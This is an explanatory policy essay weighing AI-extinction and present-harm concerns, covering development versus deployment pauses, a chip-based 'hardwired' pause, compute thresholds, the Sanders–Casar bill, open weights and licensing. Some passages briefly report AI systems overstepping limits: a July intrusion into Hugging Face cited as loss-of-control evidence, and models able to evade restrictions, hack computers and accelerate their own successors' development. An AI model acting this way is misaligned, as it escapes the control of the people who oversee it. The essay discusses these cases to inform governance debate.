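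The British House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The European Union addressed both present harms and extreme risks in its AI Act, which negotiators agreed a month after the Bletchley summit. The Act bans certain uses, requires impact assessments for high-risk systems and puts duties on the developers of the most powerful general models. One law cannot settle the matter, but this one is evidence against the view that attention to extreme risks always comes at the expense of present harms.

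The American record in 2026 is more favourable to the critics. The executives' warnings in September led to the voluntary standards they signed at the White House at the end of the month. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang also signed, Goodman reports, although both had opposed a slowdown weeks earlier. Since they were willing to sign, the standards probably placed little burden on the companies. The standards also gave nothing to people whom AI had already harmed.

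### Who benefits

AlgorithmWatch argues that companies don't risk their profits by warning of extinction. A company that gave the warning loses nothing if AI stays controllable, and profits no longer matter if AI doesn't. The company can also look responsible by paying for safety research, while a rule on discrimination or energy use would cost it money this year. Gebru told Duran in November 2026 that the warnings are a coded way of saying that the "good guys" will bring utopia if they control the machine, and anyone else will bring the apocalypse. She linked the latest round of warnings to defence contracts and to the coming share offerings of OpenAI and Anthropic.

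Some of the evidence counts against her. She recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change, and he answered that only AI could kill every human. He said this years before companies were selling chatbots or preparing to go public. Lennard concedes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. Gebru suggested that the companies were also using the danger as an excuse not to go public, but Anthropic went public two weeks later, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

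Not everyone in the AI industry likes talk of extinction. Fortune (2023) reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, considered fears of human extinction a distraction, the same word the critics use. This is evidence against the claim that such fears help AI companies in general, but weaker evidence against the claim that they help the leading ones. Cohere was not one of the leaders, and neither Gomez nor Zuckerberg would gain if people believed that only the front-runners could be trusted. The front-runners might also welcome licences that smaller rivals could not afford.

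What the companies ask for, and whether it requires them to give anything up, is a better test than their motives. The 2023 statement committed its signatories to nothing, whereas Anthropic did give something up through its delays in 2026.

### Two research fields that rarely meet

Work on extinction could also draw away researchers who would otherwise study bias or surveillance. Roytburg and Miller have the most detailed figures on how the two fields relate. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. Of these, 2,959 used only ethics vocabulary, 2,874 used only safety vocabulary and 609 used both. These totals show no sign that safety research is drawing researchers away from ethics, though the choice of conferences affects the balance.

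Their figure of 83.1% is the share of co-author links that join two people from the same field. The share is lower for each field separately, at 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, because a link between the fields counts once in the overall figure but appears in both fields' separate figures. For every collaboration between the fields, there were almost three within safety and about two within ethics.

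These percentages are consistent only if the network contains two kinds of author. But the paper classes 51% of the authors as mixed, so Roytburg and Miller must have either assigned the mixed authors to a side or left them out. The number is a sound measure of how the two sides cluster, but it doesn't show that they are isolated communities.

The gap is real but smaller on other measures. After five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are connected, against 21.5% when labels are randomly shuffled. The fields are linked through a small number of people, but most of that dependence has little to do with the divide. The paper emphasizes that 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels.

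In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field. Among the papers that do, 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of safety papers reject the other field's framing outright. The researchers did not study funding, but they say money may be a main driver of the hostility.

They recommend "critical bridging", in which researchers map the disagreements they cannot resolve and work together on selected problems that both fields share. They do not propose merging the communities or their philosophies, and they think separate lines of inquiry may be worth keeping. Only 59 of the 3,555 papers already do this. Their five suggestions for more are:

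- A joint account of what tests of an AI system can establish. Researchers in both fields complain that benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to.
- Studies of safeguards that interfere with each other. Some methods for reducing toxic language, for example, have biased models against marginalised groups.
- Technical work on open models that considers both misuse and who can afford access.
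- Research on groups of AI systems, which can fail together even if each one is safe alone.
- Public oversight of the race between companies, including audits that the companies do not control.

The second suggestion is the most useful for the dispute over distraction because it concerns cases where one camp's gains harm the people the other camp defends. Legislators will need to know about those cases whichever risk they take more seriously.

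### Are the systems merely faulty?

Many versions of the distraction argument assume that AI systems are faulty rather than powerful. Gebru, for example, told Democracy Now! that company leaders promote superintelligence "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". If the systems are only faulty, fear of their power is misplaced and time spent on it is wasted.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender stated the premise clearly in Scientific American in 2023. They called GPT-4 one of OpenAI's "text-synthesis machines" and objected, fairly at the time, that nobody could test the company's claim that its models solve problems absent from their training data, because OpenAI would not disclose the data.

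Mathematics has since provided a test that does not require seeing the training data. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859, so no training data can have contained a proof. Alpöge guided the early work, but Claude did much of the rest. The proof is also written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, so fluent nonsense would have failed the check. Nor was the result a fluke, since *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

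The premise in its 2023 form is therefore wrong, since these systems can find things that nobody knew. But that does not mean they are about to take over. Chess programs have been better than any human for decades without threatening anyone. A proof has an exact goal and can be checked automatically, and nobody is trying to stop the prover. A takeover would require a system to pursue its own aims for a long time, in a messy world, while people resisted it.

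Extinction-focused researchers can reply that a chess program only plays chess, whereas the models that prove theorems also write code and operate computers. The July intrusion into Hugging Face is better evidence for their view than any theorem the models prove, though it does not settle how dangerous such systems will become. Marcus similarly distinguishes between Coxon's testimony about what people inside the laboratories think and his prediction of human extinction, which is speculation.

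The deployment-harm advocates do not need the premise. Systems that excel at one task still fail at others. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task taken from Epoch's own work. The models relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. An official who has read about the Riemann hypothesis may be more likely to trust such a model with a benefits claim and less likely to check the answer.

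## How does pausing development differ from pausing deployment?

The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause in development but not in deployment.

Suppose a company has three models. Anyone can pay to use the public model. Only the company's own staff can use the internal model, which is stronger. The planned model should be stronger still, and the company intends to start training it next month.

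Anthropic was in much the same position in early December 2026. It was selling Fable 5.2, had postponed the pretraining of its next model, and had at least three unreleased models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes charts from Anthropic that include unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2 on the company's overall measure of ability.

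### What each pause does to the three models

Under a development pause, the company could not start training the planned model. The public model would stay on sale. The internal model is already trained, so the company could keep using it and even release it.

A weak deployment pause blocks only new releases, so the public model stays on sale and the internal model stays inside the company. A strong one also takes the public model off the market, either everywhere or in one sector such as schools. Under either kind, the company can train the planned model on schedule and use it internally.

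| | Public model | Internal model | Planned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development pause | Stays on sale | Staff keep using it, and the company may release it | Training does not start |
| Deployment pause on new releases | Stays on sale | Staff keep using it | Training goes ahead, for internal use |
| Deployment pause on all outside use | Leaves the market | Staff keep using it | Training goes ahead, for internal use |
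| Development pause plus full deployment pause | Leaves the market | Staff keep using it | Training does not start |

Staff keep using the internal model in every row of the table, because internal use is neither training nor release. A government that wanted to stop internal use would need a third rule on how a company may use its own models.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes three activities that governments may need to restrict: training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training (the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant). If a dangerous system already exists, rules about training matter less and governments have to concentrate on inference. A development pause would therefore come too late for a dangerous model that a developer has already built but not released.

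Post-training is hard to handle in a development pause. If the pause allows it, a company can keep making its internal model more capable, but if the pause forbids it, the company cannot retrain its public model to correct a bias found in an audit. Lawmakers could allow retraining only for approved repairs, but a regulator would then have to distinguish repairs from upgrades.

Either pause can also increase the activity it leaves running, because the same chips can train models or run them. During a deployment pause, a company can move chips from serving customers to research, and during a development pause, it can use the chips freed from training to serve more customers at a lower price. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide their computing power, which would let outsiders see such a shift.

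However, a long, general deployment pause could slow development too, because a company without customers loses the income that pays for training. A pause limited to schools would barely affect the company's budget, and investors might cover even a larger loss if they expected the stronger models to sell later.

### Which harms each pause reaches

| Harm | Development pause | Deployment pause |
|---|---|---|
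| Companion chatbots | Existing ones stay, and companies can build more on existing models | Ends access, if the pause covers companions |
| Biased screening of suspects or job applicants | Almost no effect | Ends it in the sectors the pause covers |
| Loss of control | Prevents stronger models but not the use of existing ones | Keeps models from the public but not from the company's own systems |
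| Energy use | Ends the largest training runs, but serving users can take more power | Cuts the power that goes to serving users, but training can take more |

A development pause would not even prevent new companion chatbots. Kirk's team made a chatbot warmer by adjusting the internal activity of an existing model, and a company could do much the same to its public model. A pause would do even less about biased screening, since much of that software is tiny compared with frontier models. The program that matched Angela Lipps's photo almost certainly took far less computation to train than any proposed limit on frontier models.

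Loss of control is harder to match to either kind of pause. A ban on releases would not have stopped the intrusion into Hugging Face, and a development pause would have stopped it only if the pause had begun before OpenAI trained the models involved.

Neither pause alone guarantees energy savings, because a company can move its chips between development and deployment. Only a limit on the number of chips or the power they draw would guarantee them.

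### Why each camp finds the other's pause inadequate

Extinction-focused researchers object that a deployment pause does not stop AI-run research. A company can use its internal model to help design the next one, then use that one to help design its successor, without releasing any of them. METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

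That estimate deserves some caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check them against the evidence.

A deployment pause also removes some scrutiny. Customers, journalists and independent researchers can find faults in a released model, but only the company's staff and invited evaluators can test an internal one.

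Some promises and bills also leave room for a developer to keep training models or using them internally without releasing them. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Sanders's office, Anthropic promised in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced its safeguards. Under the "or" reading, the company could keep its promise by delaying a release while continuing to train. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley defines "deploy" as providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", according to congress.wiki, so a duty that depends on deployment would not cover internal use.

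Deployment-harm advocates object that a development pause leaves in place the systems that are already hurting people. Police departments, employers and welfare agencies don't train frontier models, so a halt to training would not require them to change anything. A company that cannot offer a better model next year also has more reason to find new buyers for its current one. Attention-economy critics similarly object that a company can keep testing reminders, voices and flattery on its users without training a large model.

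Legislatures can still regulate existing products during a development pause, as its supporters can point out, but advocates concerned with deployment harms would have to run the same campaigns as they would without a pause.

### What piles up during a pause

Opponents of a development pause often worry about a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods unless the pause covers them too. Suppose that each year a company's stock of chips doubles and better methods double what each chip can achieve. After a three-year pause, the company has eight times the chips, each eight times as useful, so its first training run could be 64 times as powerful as its last one before the pause. Without a pause, it would have made the same progress in stages, and people would have had a chance to notice new problems at each one.

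The jump grows with the length of the pause. Some opponents add that governments would foresee the jump and be afraid to lift the pause, which would then become indefinite. That would not trouble MIRI, which wants an indefinite halt anyway, but it should concern anyone who wants only a short pause.

The worry is weaker if companies can partly get around a pause. *Is pausing AI possible*, a forum post by a supporter of a pause, estimates that a strictly enforced limit on computation would slow progress by a factor of two to four. Companies would still make progress by linking scattered machines and getting more out of each operation. Less unused capacity would then build up, but only because the pause would be closer to a slowdown.

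A government could also end a pause gradually, for example by raising the limit on training tenfold and then waiting a year. This would turn one large jump into several smaller ones, but the regulator would have to hold back companies with idle chips and impatient investors. Safety research can also accumulate during a pause, if researchers can learn as much from current models as Amodei thinks.

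A deployment pause also causes a build-up, because the company keeps training models it doesn't release. When the pause ends, the public gets a model several generations ahead of the last one it used, and schools and hospitals have had no practice with anything in between. Until then, only the company can use the stronger models.

### The "hardwired" pause

One way to reduce the pile-up is to stop making the chips. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026), David Krueger describes a plan for a "hardwired" pause that he and a team of 26 researchers set out in a paper. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI risks.

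Today's AI chips can train or run any model. Under the plan, manufacturers would stop making chips for training and build "inference-only" chips that can only run approved models. Governments would locate the existing chips and replace them. A thief or smuggler could not use the new chips to train a stronger model.

Once the training chips are gone, the imaginary company can't build its planned model. It can keep selling its public model if the authorities approve it, as they presumably would, since the plan is meant to keep current AI products running. Krueger presents this as a strength, saying that the world can stop AI "without trusting China or tanking the U.S. economy". Whether the company can use its internal model also depends on approval.

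The plan is partly an answer to the objection that rivals would continue in secret. To do so, rivals would need to hide many existing chips or make new ones covertly. Krueger's team estimates that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of existing chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) also judges a halt to chip production feasible, and secret factories for frontier chips infeasible today, because there are so few suppliers. The paper notes that ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, ASML's machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan.

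The plan is weaker on existing chips. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a LessWrong post in favour of stopping chip production, argues that it is "easy to hide a datacenter, hard to hide a silicon fab" (a chip factory). If so, it would be difficult to locate 99.9% of the chips already in data centres.

Even if the estimate is right, the missing 0.1% of chips may matter. If the world's data centres hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, the missing share would be 20,000. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic may have trained its Opus 4 models with about 25,000. The comparison is less alarming than it looks, because a secret project would have to gather its chips from many hiding places. But better methods keep reducing the number of chips it would need, and *Verifying Restrictions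 on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that controls on monitored chips cannot stop people from improving methods in secret data centres.

Krueger's claim that the new chips could not be used to advance the frontier is also a little too strong, because a model running on them could still write code and propose better ways to train its successor. Nobody could test these proposals at scale without training chips, so progress would slow greatly, but the ideas would accumulate and could be tried once the pause ended.

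The plan also assumes that the approved models are safe to run. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers a similar regime, would permit inference on existing systems because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If that changed, governments would have to monitor what the chips were doing or verify that they ran only harmless models. Locked chips would make verification easier, provided that someone refused to approve dangerous models in time.

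Chips specialised for inference already exist. Google makes one chip for large-scale pretraining and another for inference, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. Google does this for efficiency, which is different from locking a chip so that its owner cannot load an unapproved model.

The plan could be useful or harmful to deployment-harm advocates. A regulator that decides which models a chip may run could refuse a model designed to pose as a child's friend. But these advocates mostly object to how models are used, and the same approved model can summarise a doctor's notes and rank job applicants. A chip that checks only which model it is running cannot block one use and allow the other. Employers might also cite the government's approval of the model to defend how they used it.

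### Where to draw the line

A development pause needs a limit, and most proposals set it by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can estimate that number fairly easily without seeing the model. For example, if 25,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 100 days, the total is about 9 × 10^25, just under 10^26.

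The number of operations used to train a model is becoming a poor guide to what it can do. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

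Hawley's bill applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Congress Docket, so it would miss most of those models. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and since June it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently.

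Lowering a fixed compute limit helps only for a while, because training methods improve. Nesov guesses that if Fable 5.0, an earlier version of Anthropic's leading public model, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and if methods found since then make each operation three times as effective, a developer could now match it with 10^26. A limit of 10^26 would then have blocked the original but would allow a new model that matches it.

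Efficient training also makes secret projects easier. backslashN, who started the thread, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying computation. One such plan would let companies publish better methods because it assumes governments would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. A commenter concluded that secret projects are easier than the plan's designers assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require, which nobody knows.

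OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring the model instead of counting the operations used to train it. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model predicts text, and lower is better. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Loss improves with better methods as well as more chips, so using it avoids the main fault of counting operations.

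Kaplan welcomed the idea but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within its limit on loss and keep making the model more capable that way. An outside inspector would also find it harder to check a loss figure than to count chips.

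Legislators could instead ban dangerous abilities directly. Such a ban would cover efficient models as well as expensive ones, but someone would have to define those abilities and test for them, usually after a model has been built.

### A moratorium on development, deployment and sale

On 29 September 2026, civil society organisations and experts demanded a pause in both development and deployment. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives their number as more than 60, and Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces their statement. The signatories include Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, and others working on labour rights, racial justice, the environment and civil liberties.

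They want governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI immediately and to start negotiating a binding international agreement. Companies should stop developing, deploying and selling such models. Investors should stop financing them. The moratorium would last until five conditions hold:

- Independent experts assess advanced models against international safety and human rights standards before release, and certify that containment and shutdown mechanisms work.
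- Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents, known risks and failed tests.
- Companies have a continuing duty to find and prevent harm to people and the environment throughout their supply chains, with civil and criminal liability for executives as well as firms.
- Governments prohibit systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun containment.
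- Strict controls apply in critical sectors, including health and finance.

The conditions combine the camps' demands unusually well. Assessment before release and a ban on uncontrollable capabilities come from the extinction debate, and supply-chain duties and controls in health and finance are familiar from deployment-harm campaigns. The signatories also list experts' warnings of an existential threat alongside fraud, surveillance and lost entry-level jobs, without ranking them.

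The imaginary company would have to stop work on its planned model and, if its public model counted as frontier AI, withdraw that model from the market. It is less certain what would happen to the internal model, because the statement does not specify whether "deployment" includes a company's own use. The statement defines frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause "severe or widespread harm". This definition would also be hard to enforce, since it contains no numerical threshold or test.

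Much of the harm the signatories describe does not come from frontier models, so the moratorium would not stop a small face-recognition program or a cheap companion app. Those would be left to the due-diligence duties and sector controls. The conditions also do not specify who decides when governments and companies have met them.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The other far-reaching proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the bill on 23 September 2026.

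The permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers both developing and deploying superintelligence. A system counts as superintelligence if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

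The temporary pause would cover work on "advanced AI", meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

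Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

The bill's most drastic provision bans AI systems with "precursor" traits. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, the text lists six traits that could lead to superintelligence, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of them, and deployment includes internal use.

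This rule would close the gap that both pauses leave. The company could not use its internal model to help build the planned one, because it could not lawfully possess the internal model. It might have to give up its public model too. When they announced the bill, the sponsors said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research, so by their description the ban would cover products now on sale.

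Reason treats this as a defect, and it probably is a drafting error. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which would be pointless if companies had already destroyed every model that had them. A better draft would say how much acceleration of research counts, and would give companies time to remove a forbidden ability or prove they had already removed it.

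The condition for ending the pause is weak for a different reason, because it depends on whether the regulator is ready and not on whether anyone has learned to control AI. A hostile president could prolong the pause by leaving the regulator's posts empty, and a friendly one could end it quickly with lenient rules.

Some people inside the industry support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly and does not want anyone to gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and in November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would target only recursive self-improvement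 and might attract Republicans.

The narrower bill would probably keep the part that matters most to extinction-focused researchers and drop the wider pause. Neither version does much for the people deployment-harm advocates defend. For example, a landlord's face-recognition system would remain legal under both.

### Could a legislature grant both pauses?

Pausing development and pausing deployment are competing demands, though a government can both halt training and take products off the market, and the September statement calls for both. They compete more sharply than most demands because a company can move its chips from the activity a government has stopped to the one it has not. A camp that wins its own pause therefore has a practical reason to want at least part of the other.

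A development pause that forbids all improvement would also forbid the retraining that deployment-harm advocates want in order to repair biased systems. Exempting small amounts of retraining would remove most of this conflict, but it would let companies make some gains during the pause.

Bargaining could create a larger conflict. The hardwired pause appeals to businesses partly because they could keep the AI they already use. If its supporters won votes by promising that no existing product would change, a later ban on companion chatbots for children would break that promise. Supporters can avoid this by promising only that the chips will run approved models, and leaving legislatures free to decide what people may do with those models.

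A rule on internal use is compatible with pausing either development or deployment. Deployment-harm advocates could support such a rule without giving up anything they want, and extinction-focused researchers need it even if they win a halt to training.

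## Do demands about licensing, open models and competition conflict?

A pause on development or deployment would apply equally to every frontier company. The camps also disagree about which companies may build powerful models, how many such companies there should be, and who may keep copies of the models.

### Open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own computers can repair it or switch it off. Once the company publishes the weights, people copy the file and nobody can recall it. Users can retrain their copies to remove safeguards, such as a refusal to help with weapons. In a 2023 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, and suggested releasing them in stages or giving researchers controlled access.

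Many deployment-harm advocates value openness. In October 2023 Deborah Raji, who had retested the face-analysis programs with Joy Buolamwini, signed a Mozilla statement supporting it. The signatories acknowledged that people can abuse open models but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Others in the camp expect less from openness. In a 2024 article in Nature, David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that open models do little to reduce the large companies' dominance, because those companies still own the computing power.

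The urgency of the dispute depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Open models generally lag the best American closed models, but the gap is narrowing, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). In July, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in cyberattack abilities. In October, Epoch AI estimated that lag at six to seven months.

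These figures leave a short safety margin. If a closed model becomes able in January to find a dangerous kind of software flaw, a six-month lag means that open models anyone can run will have the same ability around July. Defenders have until then to repair the flaws.

Some extinction-focused writers think limits on open models don't address the most urgent danger. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that this danger is AI that improves itself, that today's open models are too weak to do this, and that smaller developers lack the computing power to try. The writer discloses working at a company that serves open models. The argument holds for now, but if a pause bound only the leading laboratories, open developers a few months behind would soon reach the same level. An American law alone would not prevent this, because most of the strongest open models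 are Chinese.

The companies' positions follow their business interests fairly closely. In July 2026 Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, organised a letter against limits on open weights. Masnick (2026) reports on the technology blog Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed days after it came out, and that Anthropic did not. Anthropic had never released an open-weight model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that it opposes blanket bans, but Masnick thinks the restrictions it supports would remove everything that makes open models good.

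A ban would also be hard to enforce. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, so export controls help only at the right chokepoints. American law complicates matters further, because a court might treat model weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled but still advises legislators to build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme for weights. Courts have traditionally required quick decisions and prompt access to a judge for licences that restrict speech.

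The demands conflict directly over whether to release any single model's weights, but they conflict less over policy as a whole, because nobody needs to keep every model secret. A legislature could leave weak models alone and require tests before a developer publishes a strong one. It could also delay publication until defenders have had time to prepare. A small language project or a university laboratory rarely needs the strongest model in the world, so today these rules would have little effect on them.

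Supporters of open models would lose more if the tests permanently blocked release than if they only delayed it. People want openness partly for scrutiny and partly for independence, and controlled access provides only scrutiny. An auditor can examine a closed model on the developer's computers, but a hospital that wants to run the model without sending patients' records to a large company needs the weights. A delay would not solve the problem for researchers focused on extinction either, because a model that could escape human control would be no safer to publish six months later unless someone had learned to control it in the meantime.

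### Licences for frontier developers

A licence is permission that a developer must get before acting, for example before training a model above some limit. Extinction-focused groups like licences because a regulator can refuse one before any harm occurs. ControlAI's 2024 plan includes national licensing, and the Sanders–Casar bill would require charters. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, tentatively proposes domestic rules on when companies may develop AI above a specified capability.

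Critics on both the left and the right see regulatory capture. Timnit Gebru made the charge from the left, and the conservative commentator Erick Erickson makes it in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). As a precedent, he cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Timothy Noah takes a middle position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026). He wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

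The capture argument depends on several steps, starting with the fixed costs of compliance, such as lawyers and safety tests, which take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $20 million bill is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. The regulator also needs experts, and most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. The last step is that the official standard comes over time to resemble what the leading companies already do, and few new developers qualify.

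The airline example supports only part of this. The Board decided whether the market needed another airline, which invited existing airlines to argue that it did not. Airlines also needed separate safety certificates. After Congress voted in 1978 to end the Board's control over entry, many new carriers started up, though they still had to meet the safety rules. A licence that tests only whether a model is safe is therefore much less open to capture than one that also considers the state of the market.

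If frontier companies wanted licences as a barrier against rivals, they should have lobbied for them consistently. They have not.

| Date | Company | Position | Would it keep rivals out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | OpenAI | Lobbied European officials against classing its general-purpose models as high-risk | No |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models | Yes |
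| 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Opposed SB 1047, a California bill on safety plans and liability for large models | No |
| May 2025 | OpenAI | Altman agreed with Senator Ted Cruz that a heavy-handed prior-approval system would be "disastrous" | No |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Supported SB 53, California's transparency law | Barely |
| September 2026 | Several leading companies | Signed voluntary standards at the White House | No |
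| November 2026 | Anthropic | Dario Amodei proposed testers who could block release and internal training | Possibly |

This record fits Gebru's complaint better than Erickson's. Gebru accuses the companies of seeking self-regulation, and most of the measures they have supported are voluntary or light. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the White House document as a path towards a standard of self-regulation, which is what worries Gebru.

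Legislators have not imposed licences either. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A House bill described in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) would add outside audits, but had not reached a floor vote by mid-September.

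The record does not show that a licensing agency would stay independent, and companies that never asked for a regulator can still capture one. Lorica (2026), who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, writes in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that it is practical in principle to test internal models before companies use them to build successors. But he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Supporters of licensing need to answer those questions whatever they think of the risk.

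Several designs could reduce the danger of capture:

- Size thresholds exempt small developers. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The cost is that a small company with an efficient training method could build a dangerous model and face few duties.
- Registration requires developers to tell the government what they are building without waiting for permission. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, examines this for frontier models. It creates less of a barrier, but a register alone cannot stop anything.
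- Regulatory markets, which Hadfield also examines, let private regulators compete to supervise companies while the government sets the goals and supervises the regulators. The competition brings in expertise, but a regulator that needs clients has a reason to be lenient.
- Public audits let outsiders check both the developer and the agency. Companies will want to keep security details and trade secrets out of them, and the redactions may cover what matters most.

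Many deployment-harm advocates would prefer to rely on liability under existing law. It needs no new agency, and courts are harder for one industry to capture than a regulator is. But liability deters poorly when the harm exceeds the company's wealth. A company worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, and after human extinction nobody could bring a claim. Liability therefore suits the harms that deployment-harm advocates emphasise, but it cannot replace licensing for the harms that extinction-focused researchers fear.

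Licensing and liability can coexist, so the two demands compete but do not directly conflict unless a statute treats a licence as a defence in court. In that case, a company with an approved model could tell an injured person that the government had already judged it safe. Legislators can avoid this conflict by stating that a licence gives no immunity, though companies would then have less reason to accept licensing willingly.

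### How many frontier companies should there be?

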